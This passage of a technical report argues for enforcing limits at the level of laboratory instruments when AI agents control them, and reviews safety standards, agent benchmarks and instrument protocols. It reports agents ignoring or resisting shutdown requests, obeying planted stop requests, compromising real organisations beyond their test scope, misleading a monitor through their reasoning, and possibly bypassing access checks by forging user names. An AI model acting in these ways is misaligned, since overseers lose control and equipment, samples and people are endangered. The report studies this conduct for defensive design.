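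The report shows how a bypass contributed to one explosion. It does not estimate how often bypasses lead to accidents, which would be difficult because investigators come to a plant after an explosion, not after a start-up in which the interlock worked. Such investigations are therefore better for finding ways a protection can fail than for estimating how much harm protections prevent.

### A safety controller that intruders could reprogram

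Large plants often have a safety controller, a computer separate from the one that runs the process. It monitors conditions such as pressure and shuts the plant down if they become dangerous. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and installed malicious software, now known as Triton, that could change how the controllers behaved. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the software caused a fault and the controllers responded with two emergency shutdowns. The shutdowns led the plant's staff to discover the intrusion.

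To their designers' credit, the controllers failed in the safe direction. But the attack showed that a separate controller isn't necessarily independent. If the network that carries ordinary commands can also be used to reprogram the safety controller, whoever controls the network may be able to remove the limit before breaking it. Controllers of this type had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but at this plant the switch was set to allow it. The switch was itself an instrument-level permission, and like Bayer's interlock, it wasn't in force when it was needed.

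Skilled attackers carried out Triton deliberately, so it is poor evidence of what a confused agent would do. But it gives a laboratory reason to check whether an agent could change an instrument's limits. An agent with a command shell on the control network and the vendor's configuration software might be able to change a limit as easily as a setpoint. If changing the limit requires someone to turn a key or connect a cable at the instrument, the agent cannot make the change with any text it produces.

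### Separate systems for control and protection

Engineers have turned experience of this kind into a discipline called functional safety, which covers protections that must act correctly to work, such as a sensor and relay that cut the power to a heater. Passive protections, such as a thick wall, fall outside the discipline. The general international standard, IEC 61508, distinguishes the control system, which runs the equipment, from the safety functions, which bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there.

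IEC 61508 gives designers a strong reason to keep protection separate from the control system. If they do not build the control system to the standard's safety requirements, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years of continuous running), even if the software has an excellent record. To achieve a lower risk, they must add protection that is sufficiently independent of the control system or build the control system itself as a safety system, which is expensive. A language model that chooses setpoints is part of the control system, and no laboratory could currently put one through the verification required of a safety system. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software, except at the lowest of its four safety levels.

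Those levels are the safety integrity levels (SILs), and each sets a range for how often a safety function may fail. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
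|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

In the earlier calculation of executed harmful commands, the enforcement reliability of 0.999 means one failure in 1,000, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. But an agent could easily move a safety function from rare to frequent use. Suppose the function fails one time in a hundred when needed. If a human operator makes one dangerous mistake a year, the function will let through an average of one per century. If an agent sends 10,000 commands a month and one in a thousand is harmful, the function has to act 120 times a year and will let through an average of 1.2 harmful commands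 a year. These failures would probably cluster, because a relay that has stuck will stay stuck until someone tests it. A protection designed as a last resort may therefore be a poor choice for catching an agent's everyday errors, and a check in the tool server or driver could refuse those commands first.

The figures in the table mainly cover random hardware failures. For mistakes in design and software, the standard prescribes methods of specification, testing and review that become stricter at higher levels, because there is no good way to calculate how likely an undiscovered bug is. In a 1983 analysis that left out programming errors, AECL's engineers put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson writes that in every software-related accident she has investigated or read about over thirty years, someone had used a risk calculation to persuade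 decision makers that the accident could not happen.

She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. By 2017 it had lost none of those in the programme. Few safety rules have a record that good, although many other things about submarines also changed over that time. IEC 61508 has no comparable figure for accidents prevented. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) are targets that experts agreed on, and a SIL 3 certificate means that assessors judged a design against those targets.

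### Safety functions in industrial robots

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies functional safety to a machine that many automated laboratories use. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The previous edition, from 2011, set a general reliability level for safety-related control, roughly equivalent to SIL 2, and allowed exceptions. The new edition is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be, with lighter requirements for small, weak robots. It also covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety.

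A typical safety function compares the arm's measured speed or position with a limit and stops the arm if the measurement exceeds it. The program that plans the arm's movements has no part in this decision, so the arm stops at the same limit whether that program is a fixed routine or an agent that has just written new code. Du and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for scientific facilities.

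ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, exists to protect people. Suppose an agent misreads a label and moves a rack of samples to the incinerator bin instead of the freezer. If the arm moves slowly and stays inside its permitted space, every safety function will work correctly and the samples will still be lost. A laboratory that wants to protect samples has to write additional limits. The standard describes a sound way to enforce those limits but doesn't explain how to choose them.

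### What official texts say about AI

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including the national cybersecurity centres of Britain and Canada, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

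The guidance allows the use of AI. CISA accepts that AI can make critical infrastructure more efficient and help people make decisions, and lists bypassed safety processes among the risks that operators have to manage. A plant could follow this advice and still let an agent suggest a new temperature, so long as something else decides whether the temperature is safe. A design in which a second language model approves the first one's commands would be harder to reconcile with the advice. The advice has no legal force and is written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so a university laboratory would adopt it by choice. It records the judgment of nine security agencies, not the results of a trial comparing plants with and without such a rule.

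The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will be legally binding on manufacturers from 20 January 2027. As of October 2026, they still work under the 2006 directive it replaces. The regulation sets requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions.

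The regulation also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This would forbid letting the agent fill in its own limits if the driver's limit counts as a safety function and an error in it could create a hazard in the regulation's sense. An error that could harm only a dish of cells probably would not create such a hazard.

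The regulation is stricter still when machine learning performs the safety function itself. If a safety component uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, an outside body must assess its compliance, rather than relying on the manufacturer's own declaration. A fixed comparison between a temperature and a limit avoids this assessment, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep learning systems out of the protective layer.

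It is uncertain how much of this will apply to laboratory agents. "Self-evolving" fits a controller that continues to learn while it works. Many language models do not change during use, but an agent built on one may keep notes or write new programs for itself, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts. The regulation also mainly governs manufacturers, whereas a laboratory often adds an agent to a machine it bought years ago. A software change can give whoever makes it a manufacturer's duties, but only if the change creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures.

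Much laboratory equipment falls outside the regulation. Equipment generally needs moving parts to count as machinery, so the regulation covers a liquid handler but not a plain heating block. It also exempts machinery designed specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That exemption covers many of the one-off rigs on which scientists are most likely to try out an agent, so their builders will have to choose the limits themselves.

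## How AI agents have misread or exceeded their instructions

How often a limit has to act depends on how often an agent sends an unwanted command, which researchers have begun to measure on real machines, in simulations and in software tasks. An agent that breaks an instruction may have misunderstood it. It may also understand the instruction but carry on because its task is unfinished (over-persistence), or recognise that a rule applies and break it anyway (knowing disregard). A driver with a limit below 98 °C refuses a 98 °C command in all three cases. The cause matters more to a laboratory that hopes to rely on clearer prompts, because these mainly help with misunderstanding.

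### A microscope agent in 2025

In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected an agent called AILA to an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. AILA controlled the microscope by writing short Python programs. They tested it on AFMBench, their benchmark of 100 tasks, some of which combine imaging with analysis and calculation. The error rate was 29% with GPT-4o, 51.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60.7% with Llama 3.3 and 66.7% with GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates describe only older models.

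Some errors involved actions nobody had requested. In one run, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip, which Mandal and colleagues considered potentially risky. They call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent may have acted from memory instead of following the instruction. They put failures to follow instructions at 15% for GPT-4o, but this figure is uncertain because the four error categories they list for that model add up to 38.3%, not 29%.

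In response, they divided the microscope's operations into general ones and critical ones, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and withheld the documentation for the critical ones from the agent. This would not have prevented the unrequested tip movement, because they classed tip control as general. Withholding documentation is also weaker than refusing a command, because a model that already knew the name of a calibration function could still write a program that called it.

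### What newer models can do

Current models do much better when the task is clear. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. They ran each model ten times and scored the programs in simulation, giving partial credit for steps such as calculating the volumes and loading the right equipment.

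| Who wrote the program | Mean score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.20 |

The nine experts were biologists with at least two years of Python experience, and each had up to five hours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a programming test may understate what such biologists can do.

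They also ran programs written by an older model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot, and all three attempts produced the intended DNA. The first drafts often contained the wrong name for a plate or an invalid gripper command. The robot's software rejected these, a person passed the error message to the model, and the model corrected the program in one attempt. The rejections made the agent more useful here, but this kind of check would not catch a valid command with the wrong volume.

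In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 operate a robot dog. It completed five tasks, including reading the sensors and detecting a beach ball, in an average of about 12 minutes over three trials. The faster of two human teams had needed 264 minutes with Claude's help. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone in August 2025 and had trouble even connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 moved the robot behind the ball but could not control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher approved its commands throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done unsupervised.

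These tests are too small to establish that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails a quarter of all runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row. The tasks were also clearly specified, so none of these experiments measures how often an agent picks the wrong meaning of a request such as "warm the sample to 98".

### Requests an agent should refuse

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice hazards in a laboratory. It used 164 tasks photographed with a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. For the more dangerous tasks, the right response is to stop and alert someone or to refuse. Humans scored 94.5% on these tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 77.1% and GPT-5.2 67.1%.

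GPT-4o, the model that moved the microscope tip, scored 70.0%, slightly more than the much newer GPT-5.2. In planning, 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans passed, compared with 32.9% of GPT-4o's, though humans reached 85.4%. Models also did worse writing their own answers than choosing from a list, so a good score on a multiple-choice safety test is weak evidence that an agent will plan safely.

Sun and colleagues scored answers and plans, but no robot carried out the plans. Their method can tell a model that misses a hazard from one that notices it but plans badly. It cannot measure how often an agent would cause an accident, partly because the instrument might reject the command.

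### Requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on software. They tested seven models with six requests, ranging from "Stop now, please" to a notice of a production emergency. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections and inserted each request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one collection, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench, whose tasks use a command line.

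Biyani and colleagues also ran a version without signatures and another in which they planted a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
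| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests to stop but also obeyed most of the false ones, while Qwen ignored every false request and nearly half the genuine ones. A stop button wired to the instrument's controller can avoid this trade-off, because text in a log file cannot trigger it and the agent doesn't have to decide whether the person who pressed it had the authority.

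In 77% of the failures without signatures, the agent continued the task without declaring that it would. Penkov and colleagues' sputtering agent likewise kept polling the instrument after someone told it to stop. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on an agent to announce that it is ignoring a stop request.

The agents in *ShutdownMod* worked on software, and on two of the three collections their commands were never run. The same failure could do more harm on an instrument. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an incorrect command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model controlling a physical robot dog sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown after the robot's camera showed someone pressing a red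 button. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

Putting an instruction in the system prompt, where operators usually put standing rules, may not make a model more likely to follow it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

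An operator can also halt an agent without its cooperation by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. This works because a model only produces output, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that resistance takes effect only when ordinary software executes that output. Cutting off the agent prevents only new commands, so an instrument also needs a safe state that it enters when commands stop.

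### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models compromised a total of three real organisations. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment.

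The missing barrier was a software setting and no instrument was involved, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake. A prompt might tell an agent that the laser is disconnected, so it can test commands freely. If someone had reconnected the laser that morning, the prompt would make the agent less careful just when its commands could operate the laser. An interlock on the laser would still work because it doesn't depend on the prompt being accurate.

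Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is the rate per run, not per command, and the three runs that Anthropic analysed closely each contained about 1,300 to 2,100 actions. The first search had missed some runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

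A connection that is either open or closed would not prevent every such failure, so an agent that needs some access also needs limits on what it can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### Why the agents went too far

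In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it acknowledged that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

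The new explanation rests largely on replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed one thing and compared what it did next. The results suggest that a false belief was not the whole explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. At one decision point, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued just as often as before, in about 45% of replays. It abandoned that course every time only when told unambiguously that the system was live.

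Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to act against it. In replays, it acted against the real system about 69% of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the target system that access was forbidden reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This suggests that the model misunderstood what it was permitted to do, although it almost never stopped to ask whether it had permission.

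Anthropic tested over-persistence with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. Three turns is short for a laboratory agent; AILA, using GPT-4o, averaged about six steps per microscope task. A limit in the driver applies equally to every command in a session, from first to last.

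Sometimes an agent carries on because it has no working way to stop. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task after making its own target unreachable, but a configuration error blocked the command. It tried seven more times before the session ended. In replays of another incident, when the instructions let an internal research model quit without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. A laboratory agent should also be able to quit without penalty, for example by using a tool that pauses the run and calls a person.

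Knowing disregard is the hardest of the three to establish. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about whether it might be causing harm, and admitted the possibility twice as often when it was promised privacy. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity but considers the results inconclusive. The company found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

| Study | What it can tell apart |
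|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Failure to follow instructions from faulty code, but not why the agent took extra actions |
| Liu and colleagues and Ilie and colleagues | Success from failure on clear tasks, but none of the three causes |
| Sun and colleagues | Missing a hazard from planning badly, but not persistence or disregard |
| Biyani and colleagues | Doubt about who sent a stop request from other reasons for continuing, through signatures and the agents' own explanations |
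| Palisade Research and Schlatter et al. | The effect of instructions on resistance to shutdown, but not the reason for it |
| Anthropic | False belief, assumed permission and persistence, through replays; knowing disregard only weakly |

In *ShutdownMod*, some agents confirmed that a stop request was genuine and still continued. On recordings of real developers' work, 60.8% of failures to stop came after the agent had successfully checked the request. Some cases that look like disregard have other explanations. One model was told to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, and it took this as a reason to finish quickly. In other cases, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

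An agent's explanation can also mislead a program that monitors it. Anthropic ran an existing language-model monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half. Limits enforced by the instrument itself avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's explanation.

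### Whether better models will be enough

There are good reasons to think this problem will shrink without new limits on instruments. Within a year, Claude went from failing to connect to a robot dog to completing most of the tasks alone. On the liquid-handling task, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 0.51 to 1.00 between versions 4 and 4.6. Misconduct has also fallen. In simulations modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In another set of simulated tasks, attempts to break out of a restricted environment fell from 59% to zero between the same two models.

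Clearer instructions also help. Mandal and colleagues found that detailed prompts made GPT-4o more reliable, and signatures reduced Fable 5's failures to stop on Terminal-Bench from 23% to none. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. A better model can also prevent mistakes that no limit on a device would catch, such as blaming software for the foaming samples at Genentech. Limits take time to maintain and sometimes block legitimate experiments. One could therefore argue that a laboratory should put its effort into a good model and precise instructions instead.

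The measured rates don't yet support relying on the model alone. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 commands in a long session, about as many as in the longest run that Anthropic analysed. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, such sessions will contain two harmful commands on average. For a 99% chance that a session contains none, the rate must be about one in 200,000 or lower. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable, a laboratory would need to observe about 600,000 commands without a harmful one.

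Published tests are far smaller. Four of the seven models in *ShutdownMod* had no recorded failures in 3,000 stop requests per model on the developers' sessions. If those requests were independent, this would show only that each model's failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The evidence is weaker than that because the requests came from only 50 sessions.

Newer models have not always behaved more safely. In the simulations where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, the older Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, which was also lower than the rate for Mythos 5.1. The exact figures are uncertain, because the program that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that they were in a simulation. A laboratory that replaced an old model with a more capable one could still have ended up with a less cautious agent, but a maximum temperature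 set in the instrument's driver would have stayed the same.

Better models may also lead laboratories to issue more commands. Opus 4.7 completed the robot dog tasks more than 20 times as fast as the human team. If a laboratory used a similar speedup to send 20 times as many commands, and the share of harmful commands fell to a tenth of what it was, the number of harmful commands would still double.

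## Permissions in established laboratory and agent protocols

Laboratories connect instruments to software through protocols, which are agreed formats for commands and replies. These protocols already include ways to refuse a command, most of which depend on who sent it. A caller permission controls who may use a function such as "set temperature". A value permission determines whether a setting is acceptable, which may depend on what the instrument is doing or holding at that moment.

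Suppose the heating block holds DNA in the morning, when 98 °C is normal, and living cells in the afternoon, when the maximum is 42 °C. That afternoon, an agent working for a biologist misreads "98" and sets the block to 98 °C. The biologist is allowed to set the temperature, so the command passes any check on the caller. A rule that refuses this command but allows the same one in the morning must depend on both the temperature and what the block holds.

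### Roles attached to each setting

OPC UA, published by the OPC Foundation, is an industrial protocol that connects machines and software from different makers. An OPC UA server presents a machine as a collection of nodes, such as measurements, settings and operations. The Foundation's Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) applies OPC UA to laboratory instruments. It divides a device into a hardware view, with details such as installation dates and calibration, and a functional view. LADS builds on the core OPC UA specifications, which contain the rules on permissions.

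An administrator grants these permissions to roles. OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions* defines a list that a server can attach to a node, stating what each role may do with it. A node without its own list uses the default for its part of the model. In an OPC Foundation example, the role Operator1 may read the measurement from one unit, while other logged-in users can only see that the measurement exists. A role can also depend on the program a person uses. In the same example, Operator2 covers two named people, but only when they connect from one operator station.

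This is useful with agents because a laboratory could let the biologist change the temperature from her own panel, but let the agent's program only read it when connecting under her name. However, write permission covers every value, so the laboratory cannot let the agent send 37 °C without also letting it send 98 °C.

An OPC UA server can also publish the normal range of an analogue setting. The server's developer decides whether to accept, reject or adjust a write outside that range, so two heating blocks that both publish a maximum of 42 °C could respond differently to the same command. Developers also have some freedom over what each role can do, because the OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture, Part 3* only suggests permissions for the standard roles, such as letting an Operator write some of the data that an Observer can read. If an official model file sets permissions for a node,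 the OPC Foundation lets developers remove some of them but not give a standard role more. If the file sets none, developers can choose the permissions themselves.

Devices can also offer a lock, which the OPC Foundation describes as a way to stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. If a colleague had locked the block for a run, the agent couldn't change the temperature. The lock wouldn't stop the 98 °C command if the agent itself held the lock.

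### Rules that depend on the state of the machine

In EPICS, the control system common at X-ray facilities, each setting is a record on a server called an input/output controller (IOC). EPICS's *IOC Access Security* describes the rules staff can write for this server. A rule can name users, computers and a level of access, and include a calculation on live values from the machine. In one example, engineers at a linear accelerator may change most settings only while the accelerator is not operating. Operators may change them at any time, and both groups must be at a listed control-room computer. Supervisors may change everything, but only after someone sets a separate value to 1, a step meant to prevent accidental changes.

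Staff could similarly protect the cells by adding a value that is 1 while the block holds cells, and letting the agent's account write to the temperature setting only when that value is 0. The server would then refuse 98 °C in the afternoon. It would also refuse 37 °C, because the rules cannot depend on the number that the caller wants to write.

An EPICS record for an analogue output can set a maximum and a minimum, and it replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. EPICS access security can prevent the agent from changing these limits. In the standard record types, the set value is one of the few fields ordinary operators can change, and changing the limits requires a higher level of access. An agent with ordinary operator access could therefore request a temperature but not raise the maximum.

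Staff could then have a second record lower the maximum from 110 to 42 °C whenever cells are in the block. This combination checks the requested temperature against whether cells are present, but staff have to assemble it themselves, and someone other than the agent has to report that the cells are there. Like the barrier-function filter, the record would also respond to a command for a higher temperature by heating the cells to 42 °C instead of refusing the command.

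Some faults cause EPICS to restrict access further. If the rules file contains an error when the server starts, the server denies all outside access. If a live value that a rule depends on becomes invalid, perhaps because a sensor has failed, that rule stops granting access.

Access security is still weak protection against a program that tries to bypass it. It is off unless the start-up script names a rules file. The client supplies the user name, so a script can give a false one, and the server applies no rules to commands that originate inside the server itself. According to the documentation, the design does not protect against a "sophisticated saboteur", and facilities should restrict the network as well. An agent that only misreads a request has no reason to forge a user name, but one that can write code might do so to get past an error. A gateway like the one Du and colleagues propose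 would help, provided that the agent's computer has no other route to the instrument.

### Safeguards for privileged users

OCS, the control system of the Simons Observatory in Chile, also asks trusted users to take an extra step before a risky operation. OCS calls the ordinary program that runs each device an "agent", but this report calls it a device program to avoid confusion with AI agents. OCS's *Access Control* sets out three privilege levels, and a client's password determines its level. Level 3 is for operations that could cause damage, long outages or a risk to the observatory's safety. Level 2 is for those that could leave a device in an awkward state, and level 1 is for everything else. A developer can set a minimum level for an operation or build in a check that depends on what the device is doing.

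In the documentation's example, starting a deep clean on a washing machine during a normal wash would abort the wash, so the caller needs level 2 and must also add the argument force=True. The extra argument is required because people sometimes use a high-privilege password for routine work, and the safeguards should stay in place when they do.

Having to type force=True may make a person stop and think, but it may not have that effect on an agent. In the washing-machine example, the refusal message includes the requirements for the call, level 2 and force=True, so an agent that routinely corrects its calls from error messages could add the argument and try again. A laboratory would do better to give the agent a level 1 password and to provide no override for a limit that should apply to everyone.

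An OCS device program can contain any check its developer can write, so it can handle both the morning and the afternoon by refusing requests for temperatures above 42 °C when the block holds cells. But OCS supplies only the privilege levels, so the developer has to write that check. One start-up option turns off all privilege enforcement, though a check that doesn't depend on privilege would still run.

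OCS also warns against protecting too much, because work becomes awkward when standard functions need many different passwords. The Bayer operators' reason for bypassing their interlock suggests this advice is sensible. The documentation recommends access control only to prevent accidental entry into unsafe or highly inconvenient states. In a laboratory, that would include heating the block to 98 °C with cells in it, but not setting an unusual but harmless temperature.

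### Limits in the definition of a command

SiLA 2 is a protocol for laboratory instruments. A server usually represents one device. CETONI's *21. SiLA 2 Add-on* explains that an XML file describes the server's features, including the commands it accepts and the parameters they need.

Three standard SiLA 2 features control which clients can use a server. The authentication feature exchanges a user name and password for an access token, and the authorization feature has clients send that token with their calls. The lock feature reserves the server for one client, which identifies itself through extra information attached to each call. SiLA's *WIP* (2021) provides example code for the lock feature. A manufacturer can build a SiLA 2 server without any of the three.

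SiLA 2 also lets a developer put a limit into the definition of a command. UniteLabs' developer tutorial *SiLA data types* lists constraints that include a minimum, a maximum, a set of allowed values and a unit. If the block's temperature parameter has a maximum of 42 and a unit of degrees Celsius, a value of 98 causes a validation error, no matter who sends it.

But the same definition applies in the morning, when the block holds DNA. To allow 98 °C then, the developer has to either raise the maximum for the afternoon as well or add a check to the command for what the block holds.

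Declaring a constraint doesn't guarantee that any software enforces it. *ServerInformation*, an entry in SiLA's code repository, is a request for the code to reject server types, versions and vendor addresses that violate constraints the standard had already specified. UniteLabs says its software validates data from end users before submission. If a laboratory's only check runs in the client, an agent that writes its own client can skip it. The laboratory can test whether the server also enforces a limit by sending it an out-of-range value directly, preferably with the heater disconnected.

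### Tokens and hints in MCP

MCP is the only one of these five protocols made for language models, but unlike MHS and LAP, it is not made specifically for instruments. Its specification requires tool servers to have proper access controls but makes its own authorization method optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies that method to servers accessed over HTTP. A server that runs locally alongside the agent takes its credentials from the computer's environment instead.

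Over HTTP, a separate authorization server issues the client an access token, after getting the user's approval if necessary. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". The tool server checks that the token was meant for it. If a scope is missing, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes the call needs. The server may also show each caller only the tools that its scopes allow, so an agent with read-only access to the heating block might never see the tool for setting the temperature.

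Scopes usually describe functions, but a server can also determine which scopes a call needs from its arguments. A programmer could therefore require an extra scope for any temperature above 42 °C. If the server refuses a call because a scope is missing, a client acting for a user should request a new token with that scope and the ones it already had, so approvals can accumulate. If the biologist approved high temperatures for the DNA in the morning, the agent may still hold that scope when it misreads the request in the afternoon.

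A fixed limit is simpler because a tool's input schema can include a minimum and a maximum for each number. If the maximum is 42, a server that validates its inputs refuses a value of 98. But the programmer again has to write the check for a limit that applies only when the block holds cells.

The specification also recommends that a person be able to deny any tool call, and that the client show the inputs first. This would catch some mistakes, but a biologist who typed "98" may well approve a prompt that shows 98.

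Client programs often use a tool's annotations to decide whether to show such a prompt. The annotations indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it interacts with outside systems. The server's author writes them and could label a tool "read only" even though it moves a motor. A client that relied on that label might let the agent move the motor without prompting anyone.

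Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The default values classify a tool without annotations as capable of making destructive changes. During the design, one of the protocol's creators asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and the compromise was to call every annotation a hint. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that guarantees need firmer controls, such as network restrictions.

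Even an accurate annotation is too coarse for the heating block. Setting the temperature to 98 °C destroys the cells and setting it to 37 °C does not, but both calls use the same tool and so have the same annotation. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering annotations that apply at the time of a call. These might reflect the requested temperature, but a client would still have to trust the server that supplied them.

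### How often anyone uses these features

Specifications show what a protocol allows or requires, but there is little evidence about which features laboratories switch on. Staff at the ISIS neutron source in England do use EPICS access security. *IOC Access Security*, part of the documentation for the ISIS control system, IBEX, describes a "manager mode" for protected settings and gives a real example, the jaws that shape the beam on the Polaris instrument. IBEX also has gateway rules that give full control to listed computers.

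Support for roles in OPC UA was slow to arrive. When a developer, Christopher (2020), asked about them on the forum of Prosys, which sells OPC UA toolkits, a moderator answered that the company's server software did not support them and that he or she thought nobody had asked before. In August 2025, role-based security became a separate part of the international standard, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025), but its publication doesn't show how many instrument makers have adopted it.

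*Feature/authorization* (Timothy, 2023) proposed adding an authorization mechanism to the SiLA 2 Java library, so developers who used the library before then may have had to write their own. The laboratory automation society SLAS lists a rating of 4 for SiLA 2's adoption, but this rating covers the protocol as a whole, not its access controls.

According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode, and many MCP servers have no annotations. A survey by the company Astrix Security found that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, the framework behind MCP's access tokens. Hyrax (2026) cites the survey secondhand, through a Microsoft team. Neither figure comes from laboratories, and some of the servers without OAuth may run locally, where the specification advises against it. Even so, a laboratory that installs an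 MCP server for an instrument should not assume that the server checks who is calling it.

The table follows the afternoon's 98 °C command, from an agent whose account may set the temperature.

| Protocol | What an operator can forbid | Where the check runs | What the implementer decides or supplies | What happens to 98 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA, including LADS | Reading, writing or using a node, by role | OPC UA server | Which nodes have permissions, and how to treat values outside a published range | Accepted, unless the server rejects or adjusts out-of-range values |
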